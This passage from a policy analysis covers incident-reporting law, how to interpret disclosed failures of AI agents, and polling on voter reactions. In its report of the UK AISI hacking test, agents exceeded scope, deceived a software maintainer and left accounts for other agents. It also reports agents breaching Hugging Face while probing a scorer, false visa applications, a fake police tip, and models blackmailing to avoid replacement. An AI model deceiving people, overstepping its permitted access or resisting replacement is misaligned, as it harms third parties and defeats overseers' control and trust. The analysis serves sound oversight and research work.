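Securities rules have a similar limit. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material, meaning important to investors. OpenAI and Anthropic were private during the summer's incidents. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is public, but the rule covers incidents that endanger a company's own systems or information. When a Gemini model got into another company's service by guessing, the rule was more relevant to that company than to Alphabet. Even if the rule had applied to Alphabet, three small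 break-ins would hardly have been material to a company of its size.

Anthropic will face stricter duties if it goes public. According to Hoefer's article, it filed a registration statement (Form S-1) for a planned share offering in late October 2026. A company must describe its material risks in this document, and investors can sue over important errors or omissions. This gives Anthropic a legal reason to disclose safety failures that it might otherwise leave out.

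Still, an incident's importance to investors is only loosely related to its importance for safety. Twenty failed visa applications would probably not affect Anthropic's share price, although a regulator might learn a lot from them. A long outage that caused Anthropic to lose a major customer might be material even if it had nothing to do with safety.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers, for example by making inaccurate claims about safeguards or concealing known weaknesses. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. These rules make voluntary disclosures more trustworthy, but they also expose companies that disclose to a legal risk they could sometimes avoid by saying nothing.

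### Federal demands since October 2026

The White House toughened its position on reporting on October 9, when its Super Intelligence Force responded to Anthropic's disclosures by demanding that AI companies report security incidents immediately. According to *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, from the Polish broadcaster RMF24, the statement called notification a critical national security duty and warned that the administration would not tolerate late reports. The task force's head, Jay Clayton, also demanded that Anthropic be fully open with the public and those affected.

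UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* points out that the statement named no penalty and no way of checking compliance. A task force cannot create an enforceable duty by announcing one. Congress would have to pass a law, or an agency would have to use its existing powers. Clayton seemed to recognise this eight days later in an interview described in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, where he used the visa case to explain why the task force was considering mandatory reporting.

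A developer might still think it unwise to ignore the demand. Clayton is also director of national intelligence, and the task force's other leaders include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Another leader, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, is designing the process companies will use to report breaches and other incidents to federal officials. The task force has 120 days from October 4, or until about February 1, 2027, to make its recommendations.

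The October 16 guidance from NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is more detailed. Three of its ten practices concern reporting, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A developer should notify everyone whose systems the agents exploited, including parties whose systems were used only to reach the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' security staff. After meeting its legal duties, it should voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses, and explain why the agents acted as they did. It should also share information publicly "when and where required", which adds little for a company with no legal duty to publish.

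If these practices had existed and OpenAI had followed them, NIST and the NSA could have known about its agents more than six weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face. Some of the agents had reached the internet by May 26, which looks like a control incident under the federal definition. SB 53 would almost certainly not have required a report in May, since it did not require one in July.

The October practices are voluntary but could acquire legal force. National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a developer has acted reasonably, which would matter in a lawsuit. They could also gain force through SB 53, which lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Developers may then choose to follow the federal standard, and those that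 do violate state law if they break it. The October practices might not qualify, because they are recommendations and seem to set no fixed deadline for reporting to government. If the office did designate them, California might no longer receive the reports itself.

The most recent federal step came on December 3, when officials met the six companies that had signed the voluntary White House accord in September. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the White House statement. The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They also promised a timetable for technical controls that would stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. In the commitments Sputnik quotes, the companies do not promise to report incidents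 to the government or the public, though an auditor might find failures that a company had missed or hidden.

### Proposals to widen reporting

Most proposals would require developers to report before anyone is hurt. Arnold and Llerena think developers should report any event that would change what the government or the public believes about the risks. This would cover unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological abilities, and failures of safety or security measures. Either deception or loss of control would be enough to trigger a report, but developers would not have to establish either one before reporting. GovAI would extend mandatory reporting to near-misses, which Wei and Heim count as incidents.

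A broader trigger would bring in more reports, some of them trivial, but at present the number would probably be manageable. The Mitiga executive's estimate of roughly 30 disclosed agent actions between July and October would imply about 100 a year, which a small office could read. Near-misses could be far more numerous, particularly if developers had to report every attempt that a monitor blocked. Arnold and Llerena suggest regular summaries for most events and a rapid notice only for the most severe, with the full account due once engineers have contained the problem. They would also keep today's narrow categories for any duties more burdensome than a short report.

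Both proposals would cover models that a company uses only internally. California's law already applies to these models because it covers developers once they begin training. The obstacle in California is the harm threshold, and in Europe it is the link to the market, so the two laws need different amendments. Because a reporting duty can discourage companies from looking for problems, Arnold and Llerena would also set minimum requirements for risk assessments.

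Reports would also have to include more detail. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to investigate, because officials often cannot know which details they need until after a serious event. GovAI wants independent investigations of the worst incidents and near-misses, and rules on which data developers must preserve. It also recommends more reliable ways to trace an AI agent to the company running it, because officials may otherwise not know which company had a duty to report.

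The fourth change concerns who can update the reporting trigger. Every year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered. The department can only advise, and its required review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident. Legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers. Newsom's spokesperson defended SB 53 to Mission Local by saying that it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", which is true only of part of the law.

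Arnold and Llerena would give agencies a narrow power to revise what developers report. Opponents can object that an agency might keep adding duties that no legislature voted for, and keeping the power narrow only partly addresses this. But if every change requires a new statute, the reporting trigger will lag well behind the technology, because the leading models change several times a year. California's choices are likely to matter elsewhere too, as Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*. New York and Illinois have already adopted the same definition of an incident.

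California and Australia have responded with proposals that are not yet law. On November 18, California published recommendations for new legislation, including safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026). On November 10, Australia's government announced that it would require frontier companies to report incidents promptly to a new safety regulator. A parliamentary committee there has since called for clear deadlines and some protection for companies that report (Piper Alderman, *Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026).

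All these proposals assume that a large developer is watching the model and can report what it does. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a risk that does not fit this assumption. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm able to change its strategy as it spread from one device to another. The developer of such a model may have no logs of how people use it, and the model may be well below the 10^26 threshold. Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting for these systems. California's portal accepts reports from the public, but the law requires the state to review only those that developers submit.

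## What a disclosed failure shows about risk

An accurate report of a safety failure can mislead readers about the danger. A model may behave well in ordinary use but badly in a laboratory test where testers have removed its safeguards and given it an impossible task. Legislators need to know the conditions in which a failure happened before they use it as evidence for or against a rule.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

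One success in a thousand attempts is enough to show that a model can do something, such as break into a server. A model that fails every time may still have the ability, because a better prompt or more time might bring it out. A model's tendency to do something is how often it does it in given conditions without being asked. To estimate that, testers need many runs in conditions like the ones they want to know about.

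A single test rarely measures both a model's ability and how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models internet access and switches off the developers' filters to find out the most a skilled attacker could do with the models, as AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but the rate of misbehaviour in these tests is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use.

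A model's ability to cause harm matters most for misuse and theft, since a criminal will try to bring that ability out however the model usually behaves. When a model acts without instructions, its tendency to cause harm matters just as much, and even a very low tendency may not be reassuring. If agents carried out 10 million tasks a day and one in 100,000 went seriously wrong, there would be 100 serious failures daily.

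### Questions to ask about a failure

The table lists the facts that most affect how a reader should interpret a failure. Some of the questions come from the list Arnold and Llerena compiled after the Hugging Face breach.

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What did the operator ask for, and was it possible? | A model that follows an order to break in has shown only ability. An impossible task can push a model towards methods it would otherwise avoid. |
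| Which safeguards were off? | The missing safeguards might have stopped the same action in the public version. |
| Can the public use this model in this form? | If not, the immediate risk comes from the developer's own testing and internal use. |
| How many runs were there, and how many did anyone review? | Ten failures could be 10 in 20 runs or 10 in a million. |
| How did anyone find the failure? | A search aimed at failures finds more of them than routine monitoring. A lucky discovery suggests that there are others. |
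| Did the model have reason to think it was in a test? | It may behave differently when it believes the consequences are real. |
| Who else has confirmed the facts? | Victims and outside investigators may have records that the developer did not select. |

Arnold and Llerena also wanted to know whether OpenAI's agents were "helpful-only" models, which developers train to carry out requests but not to refuse harmful ones. A failure by such a model is weak evidence about the version customers use, but stronger evidence about the developer, which chose to run a model without refusal training and had to contain it by other means.

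How a failure was found matters most when researchers were looking for one. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) invented workplace scenarios, tried them on models from six developers and adjusted them until something went wrong. They then ran the scenarios 20 times on each model. They warn that 20 runs can show that a behaviour recurs but are too few to rank the models. A model that misbehaved 5% of the time would have about a 36% chance of showing no failures in 20 runs (0.95^20). They had also developed some scenarios on particular models, so another model's low score might mean only that they had not found its weak point.

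### The UK institute's 122 runs

In July 2026, AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. The models had internet access and ran without the developers' cyber filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test, some of them aimed at real people. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and deceive its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

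Models went out of bounds in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8%. Dividing the 19 out-of-bounds actions by 122 would give about 16%, which is wrong because some runs contained several actions. The rate differed widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and took 17 of the actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models never went out of bounds in their combined 44 runs.

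If the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval around the 8% would run from about 4.5% to 14%. But one agent left accounts and instructions online for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Counting nine separate failures by Mythos 5 therefore overstates the evidence, and the interval should be wider.

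In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also put agents under unusual pressure by leading them to believe that they could not solve the challenge without going beyond their scope. AISI thinks this contributed to the behaviour but does not fully explain it, because agents did the same things in other runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people online, though few employers tell new staff not to invent false identities.

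According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", after a genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. The term suggests a model that is too single-minded rather than hostile. The maintainer would have suffered the same harm either way, but an engineer trying to fix the model needs to know whether it was single-minded or hostile.

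On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The behaviour had begun on July 25, but AISI had nothing watching the test itself, so the alert came from general security monitoring. Staff then checked all 122 runs with automated scans and by hand, which makes the denominator of any failure rate more trustworthy than in most reports.

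The runs are good evidence that a current model can carry out a sustained deception that nobody asked for. They do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the public cannot get these models in this form. The 8% rate might be more relevant to other laboratories. AISI writes that open internet access and disabled filters have been common in frontier testing, and a developer that still tests this way should not assume its own rate is close to zero.

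News coverage can include the details of a disclosed failure. Scientific American, for example, reported that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the agents had not broken out of their sandboxes.

### How the blackmail test changed in the telling

Anthropic's best-known test result, Claude Opus 4's threat to reveal a fictional engineer's affair, got less careful treatment. Anthropic followed up the May 2025 test with a study of 16 models. According to the passage Willison quotes, models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets "when that was the only way" to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. The claim therefore applied only to scenarios in which researchers had closed off the alternatives.

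In February 2026 an old video clip spread on X in which Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's UK policy chief, said yes when asked whether Claude had been ready to kill someone. NDTV's *This AI Model "Was Ready To Kill Someone"* (2026) reported that Claude had planned the murder of an engineer who wanted to shut it down, though it mentioned further down that the company emails were fictional. The News' *Claude AI shutdown simulation sparks fresh AI safety concerns* covered the same remarks but described an imaginary engineer and a tightly controlled exercise.

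Lynch and colleagues recall that the 2025 research included a simulated murder scenario as well as blackmail and corporate espionage, so the journalists had not invented the killing. McGregor had also left out the conditions before the journalists did, by giving a one-word answer in the clip.

Politicians used the result in similar ways. In January 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Goldsmith told a House of Lords committee that the world had already seen "a glimpse of what losing control looks like", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). He said that an Anthropic system had tried to blackmail "its managing engineer" in an experiment, but did not mention that the engineer was fictional. He then called for a ban on developing superintelligence until people know how to control it. Another speaker in the Lords, quoted by Church Times, attributed the blackmail to "early experimental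 examples of super AI".

Claude Opus 4 was an ordinary commercial model, and nobody had lost control of it. The researchers had written the scenario and could end it at any time. Goldsmith could fairly have argued that a model that chooses blackmail under pressure might be hard to control once it has real power. But that is a prediction based on the test, and his listeners could easily have thought he was describing something that had happened.

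Representative Neal Dunn was more careful when he questioned Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark at a congressional hearing in June 2025. Dunn stressed that the blackmail had taken place in an experiment and asked if he should be worried. Clark said no, because AI companies do this kind of research and publish it. His answer is reasonable for a danger that a company finds in a planned test, but less comforting for one like Anthropic's visa applications, most of which went unnoticed for about 13 months.

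### What later models did

Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs in some versions of a blackmail test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test. After that report, heise wrote in *Anthropic finds answer* that "the problem is now considered solved".

Anthropic found that training a model on prompts very similar to the test could greatly reduce blackmail without improving the model's behaviour in a separate, broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate close to zero after training on artificial scenarios of this kind, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations unlike its training.

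Anthropic had more success when it taught models the reasons for behaving well. In one experiment, a model initially misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over tests for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training on examples of a model resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote the examples so that the model also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3%. Training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked just as well with far less data. It also improved the model's results in the broader assessment, which is the best evidence that the models learned something more general than how to pass the test.

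NDTV's *Why Did Claude AI Try To Blackmail An Executive?* says that the changes lowered blackmail from around 96% to around 3%. The two figures are not comparable, because the 96% was for Claude Opus 4 on the blackmail test, while the 3% was an average across three tests for an experimental version of Claude Sonnet 4. However, Anthropic's published blackmail rate for its newer models is zero.

Anthropic acknowledges that its methods cannot yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the first model to pass the blackmail test completely, yet it sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. This smaller failure shows that a perfect score on one test guarantees little about how a model will behave in other situations.

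### What a rising count can mean

The number of published incidents depends on how many tasks agents perform, how often they fail, how many of those failures someone detects and how many the developer discloses:

published incidents = tasks × failure rate × share detected × share disclosed

The number of failures a company publishes can rise even when each task is no riskier than before. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks in a year and fail seriously in one of every 10,000, or 100 times. Staff detect 40% of these failures and the company publishes half of those, or 20. The next year the agents carry out two million tasks and fail at the same rate, but staff detect 60% of the 200 failures and the company publishes three-quarters of those, or 90.

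A falling count can be just as misleading. If the failure rate had doubled on the same number of tasks but detection had dropped to 15%, the company would have published 15 incidents instead of 20.

A rise in the count of failures still matters when greater use explains it. In the first example, the true number of failures doubled, and the number of people affected also doubled, other things being equal. A regulator deciding how many inspectors to hire should therefore consider the total, although a customer deciding whether to trust an agent with a task should look at the rate.

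Monitoring and candour clearly contributed to the increase in disclosed incidents in 2026. After July, developers searched old transcripts and published cases they had missed, some of them quite mild. CNA reports that outside researchers identified further incidents that they linked to OpenAI's agents. AISI is now auditing its own past tests, which could add incidents from earlier years to the record.

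The danger may have grown as well. AISI says it had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people with such messages. This is some evidence that the models have changed, but it would be stronger if AISI had finished the audit first.

Totals also depend on the unit counted. AISI's July case could count as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions. Aviation authorities avoid some of these problems by publishing accidents per 100,000 flight hours. Developers could similarly state how many agent runs they reviewed and in how many of them an agent crossed a limit. The Mitiga executive's estimate of disclosed agent actions has no such denominator, so nobody can turn it into a rate. Developers could also run the same test with the same monitoring on each new model.

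### Whether alarming disclosures serve the companies

Some critics think developers publish frightening results because doing so benefits them. A company that announces that its model can break into computer systems is also telling investors and customers how capable the model is. Public fear may also lead to rules that a large company can afford to follow and a small competitor cannot, which is a form of regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar accusation the next month and said the real target was open-source models.

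Anthropic has used its test results in political argument. While supporting SB 53 in 2025, Dario Amodei told KQED about worrying behaviour in tests of Claude 4, and said that the bill would require transparency that Anthropic already practised. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Backs SB 53* that the company argued a legal duty would stop rivals from dropping their safety commitments to gain an edge. Such a duty would require little change from Anthropic and more from its less careful competitors.

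But SB 53 does little to protect big companies from smaller competitors, because its heavier duties apply only to large developers. Smaller developers must also file reports, but these are brief and cover very rare events, so they are hardly a barrier to entry.

The critics have a better example in the draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026. In June the company had called for governments to have the power to block dangerous models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the draft, which Politico obtained in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage.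 The bill would also override some state laws and let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model*, objected that the scheme in Anthropic's draft bill would give AI companies significant discretion. Newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz also found the terms unacceptable in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). That article includes a reply from Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. Both critics worried that the bill was too weak. A company may shape regulation in its own interest, but this draft does not fit the theory that Anthropic exaggerates danger to get strict rules.

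The marketing explanation is more plausible for some disclosures than others. A claim that a model has extraordinary hacking skills could attract customers. The commercial appeal is less obvious when a company admits that a test had an internet connection nobody knew about, or that staff saw a warning and let the agents continue.

Such admissions can also hurt a company. After Anthropic revealed on July 30 that its models had entered three organisations' systems, a letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026) called for a full congressional investigation of the company's "culpability" and raised possible negligence. A reputation for building powerful models can have drawbacks too. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).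 The lawmakers' announcement does not link the controls to anything Anthropic had disclosed, so they show only that the government may restrict a model it considers powerful.

A company's motive does not settle whether its report is true, and for several of the 2026 failures readers do not have to rely on the company's word. Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI did, and the State Department confirmed the number of visa applications. AISI sells no models, and it blamed its own test design for part of what happened in July. It has an interest in showing that its work is necessary, but GitHub, where the agents tried to plant the code, does not, and it confirmed that the agents had broken its rules.

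## How news of failures affects voters

News of a safety failure can influence an election only if voters hear about it and think it matters. Some of them must then change their minds about regulation and care enough about the subject for it to affect their vote. Pollsters have asked often about AI in general but rarely about particular failures, so much of the evidence is indirect.

### Who hears about a failure

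No representative poll seems to have measured how many Americans had heard of the Hugging Face breach. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the opinion research firm held that summer with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Most participants had not heard of the breach before their session. It came up in the sessions on August 13 and 20, three to four weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible.

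Focus groups are too small to give a national figure. Engagious does not say how many people took part, but suppose 24 of 40 participants had not heard of the breach. Even if the firm had picked them at random from the whole country, the national share could be from about 45% to 75%.

Awareness of AI's dangers was probably higher by late September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, completed on September 20, in which 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. But someone could have seen Dario Amodei on television without learning that AI agents had broken into another company, and people tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news.

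News of a failure may mainly reach people who know AI better and view it more favourably than typical voters do. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 US adults that ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI's admission. About a quarter had heard little or nothing about AI. Among people who had used AI many times in the past month, 91% had heard at least a moderate amount about it, compared with 53% of those who had not used it at all. Only 29% of the frequent users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 54% of non-users. Frequent users may therefore be harder to alarm, but more of them have a favourable view that could change.

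### Opinion before and after the breach

Large majorities were uneasy about AI before the breach. In May 2026, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was progressing too quickly (Çelebi, *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*, 2026). On June 10 and 11, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between mandatory safety standards for the most advanced models and no regulation. They chose standards by 78% to 8% (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

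An advocacy group can choose poll questions that favour its position. The institute's description of mandatory standards mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, which few people would oppose. The institute also published results for other wordings, and support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question. Support for banning a local data centre was 57% when the alternative was one built under no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative was one with mandatory safeguards.

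Wording affects poll results so much that only questions repeated by the same pollster are a good guide to changes in opinion. The difference between YouGov's 71% in May and the 64% who told AP-NORC in September that AI was developing "too fast" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*) is therefore weak evidence that the breach calmed people down.

The table shows some questions that pollsters asked more than once. CNA reported the October Reuters/Ipsos results, and the longer comparisons come from Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which covers a series of surveys by a team there.

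| Pollster and question | Earlier result | Later result | Was the later poll after OpenAI's statement of July 21? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | About 62%, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 | Yes |
| Reuters/Ipsos: the government should not use AI to choose targets for military strikes | 49%, August 2025 | 57%, October 2026 | Yes |
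| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | Yes, but so was most or all of the earlier one |
| Annenberg: government has done too little to regulate AI | 65%, February–March 2026 | 68%, June–July 2026 | No |
| Annenberg: opposed to new data centres in their area | 49%, February–March 2026 | 61%, June–July 2026 | No |
| Rutgers: angry about AI | 19%, late 2024 | 30%, July–August 2026 | Partly |
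| Rutgers: confident that AI will act in the public interest | About 46%, late 2024 | 46%, July–August 2026 | Partly |

The question about AI getting out of control is the closest to what happened at Hugging Face. Reuters/Ipsos asked 3,526 registered voters this question in a six-day survey that ended on October 5. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all confirmed that their models had got into other organisations' systems, and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with his warning about human extinction. The share of voters who agreed was still roughly the same as 14 months earlier.

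This makes it unlikely that the incidents caused a large and lasting rise in the number of people who fear losing control of AI, unless something else was pushing the number down. A small rise is still possible. The October poll had a margin of error of 2 points, and if the 2025 poll had the same margin, the difference between them has a margin of almost 3 points (√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8). The polls are also too far apart to show whether concern jumped in late July and then faded.

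An overall figure can also stay flat while groups move in opposite directions. Rutgers found that between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. The overall figure barely changed. Totals can also hide growing worry, since a voter who was slightly worried about losing control of AI in 2025 and very worried a year later would count as a yes in both Reuters/Ipsos polls.

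Concern might also have fallen if the incidents had not happened. Rutgers found that the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72% between late 2024 and the summer of 2026. If using AI makes people more comfortable with it, worrying news could have offset a decline in concern. This is a guess, since people who already liked AI may have been more willing to try it.

The September rise in the share who see AI's impact as negative, from 36% to 39%, is weak evidence of a real change, because chance alone could easily produce a 3-point difference if the August sample was about the same size. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) makes a stronger claim, at least in its headline. YouGov's poll of September 18–21 need not contradict the flat Reuters/Ipsos series, because concern could have dipped after August 2025 and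 then recovered.

Annenberg's surveys cannot measure the effect of the breach, because the second one ended before OpenAI took responsibility. They do provide a baseline for what to expect without the breach. The share of people who thought government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 2.5 points between the two surveys (95% confidence interval: −2.1 to +7.2). If a third survey that autumn had found that 70% held this view, the result would have been consistent with a slow rise that began before the breach.

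The Annenberg surveys could detect a large change in opinion. They recorded an 11.8-point rise in opposition to local data centres (interval 6.9 to 16.6). The rise was about the same among the 1,241 people who answered both surveys, so it was not just due to asking different people. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell slightly, from 42% to 39%, which could be chance. Views on data centres can evidently change a lot without much change in views on AI.

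The Rutgers survey of 5,154 adults ran from July 5 to August 1, so some people answered before the breach became public and others afterwards. It found that 59% wanted strict regulation and 25% wanted minimal regulation. Anger has risen a lot since late 2024, but that period includes more than a year and a half of news about jobs, schools and electricity bills as well as safety. Rutgers recruited people from online panels using quotas, which makes its figures less certain than those from a random sample.

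### Experiments on information about AI

An experiment can separate the effect of a piece of news from the effects of other events at the time, because the researchers decide at random who sees it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025) describe one they ran on June 19–21, 2024. They divided 1,985 Americans into four groups of nearly 500. One group read about campaigns that used AI to deceive voters, another read about AI in a campaign's internal work, a third read about AI in a campaign's outreach to voters, and the fourth read nothing.

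The researchers then asked whether there should be an immediate, temporary ban on building, training and using powerful AI systems. Of those who read nothing, 29% agreed, compared with 38% of those who read about deception. The 95% confidence interval for this 9-point difference is roughly 3 to 15 points.

This effect is surprisingly large, because a deceptive campaign video gives little reason to stop training every powerful model. People seem to have generalised from one bad use to the whole technology. Those who read about deception also gave safety more priority over innovation and felt less personal control. Some may have endorsed a ban just to express disapproval.

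Support for a ban also depends on the alternatives offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between a ban on more powerful systems and mandatory safety standards, only 21% chose the ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A rise in support for halting AI may therefore be better evidence that people want some stronger rule than that they want a halt specifically.

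Jungherr and colleagues ran a second experiment with 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, in which they named the party that had used AI deceptively. As in the first experiment, reading about deception increased support for halting AI. Among Democrats, support rose whichever party was responsible. But participants did not rate the offending party noticeably lower, even if they supported its opponents. They seem to have blamed the technology more than the politicians. If voters react to frontier-model failures in the same way, news of a failure could increase demand for regulation without reducing votes for legislators who oppose it.

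The comparison is imperfect because a campaign that makes a fake video is misusing AI, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without instructions to do so. Voters might find the break-in more frightening or see it as a technical mishap. The survey also asked for people's opinions in the same session as they read the text, so the researchers could not tell how long the effect would last. On the other hand, as Jungherr and colleagues point out, a short text may have less effect than weeks of vivid news coverage.

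Differences between the parties may also have changed. Among participants in the 2024 experiment who read nothing, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported a ban. By September 2026, YouGov found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

Other research links the belief that AI is risky to support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals whose features varied at random. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety before innovation, and this preference was stronger among those who considered AI risky or unpredictable. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, found a similar link in a 2023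 US survey that asked about slowing down or banning advanced AI.

One would therefore expect a failure that makes AI seem riskier to increase support for safety rules, but neither study tested this by changing people's sense of risk. Someone who dislikes AI in general might call it risky and want government to restrict it, and news of another failure might change neither opinion. Bullock and colleagues also found that people who trusted government more were more likely to support regulation. A voter who distrusts both the companies and the government may be alarmed by a failure and still not want new rules.

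An effect that is strong in an experiment can be hard to detect in a national poll, because many voters never hear the news. Suppose the Hugging Face breach raised support for regulation by 9 points among voters who heard about it, and that 30% did. Support among all voters would rise by only 2.7 points, too little for a comparison like the Reuters/Ipsos one to detect reliably. The flat polls are therefore compatible with a real effect on the minority of voters who heard about the breach.

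### When the breach persuaded and executives did not

Engagious tested reactions to the breach more directly, though with much weaker methods. In its dial tests, participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen to a message. In the first round, on July 28 and 29, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

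For the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face breach. It reports "a sizable persuasive effect" and says many participants were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to them. This makes sense, because a listener can dismiss an executive's prediction as self-serving but will find it harder to dismiss something that has already happened.

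Still, the result is only suggestive. The groups were small, and Engagious had no control group that heard the old script in August. Participants in the second round may have been easier to persuade, or several more weeks of AI news may have affected them. Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, and any of these changes could have made the whole message more convincing. It replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. It also acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction, which may have made some sceptics less resistant.

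Engagious was looking for an effective message rather than measuring what voters think. It described a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails" in its summary and called the arguments in the opposing, optimistic script weak. A firm hired by AI companies might have written a better optimistic script.

The participants also heard a simplified story, in which a model escaped, hacked others and acted deceptively. The last session took place six days before METR and Redwood reported that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how an automated scorer worked. Some participants might have found that explanation less sinister, while others might have been more alarmed to hear that about 700 agents took part, or that OpenAI's staff had seen warnings and let the test continue.

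Participants in the July round had supported all six proposed policies, including compulsory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The breach could therefore change people's fears much more than their support for the policies. Even in August, conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to the idea of "more regulation". Some liberals liked the measures but doubted that government would enforce them competently.

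### Wanting regulation and voting for it

A voter can strongly favour AI regulation and still choose a candidate who opposes it, because other issues matter more to them. Political scientists call the weight a voter gives an issue its salience. Most AI polls measure attitudes rather than salience. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for government to keep AI under human control, but they did not have to choose between that and lower taxes or a preferred party.

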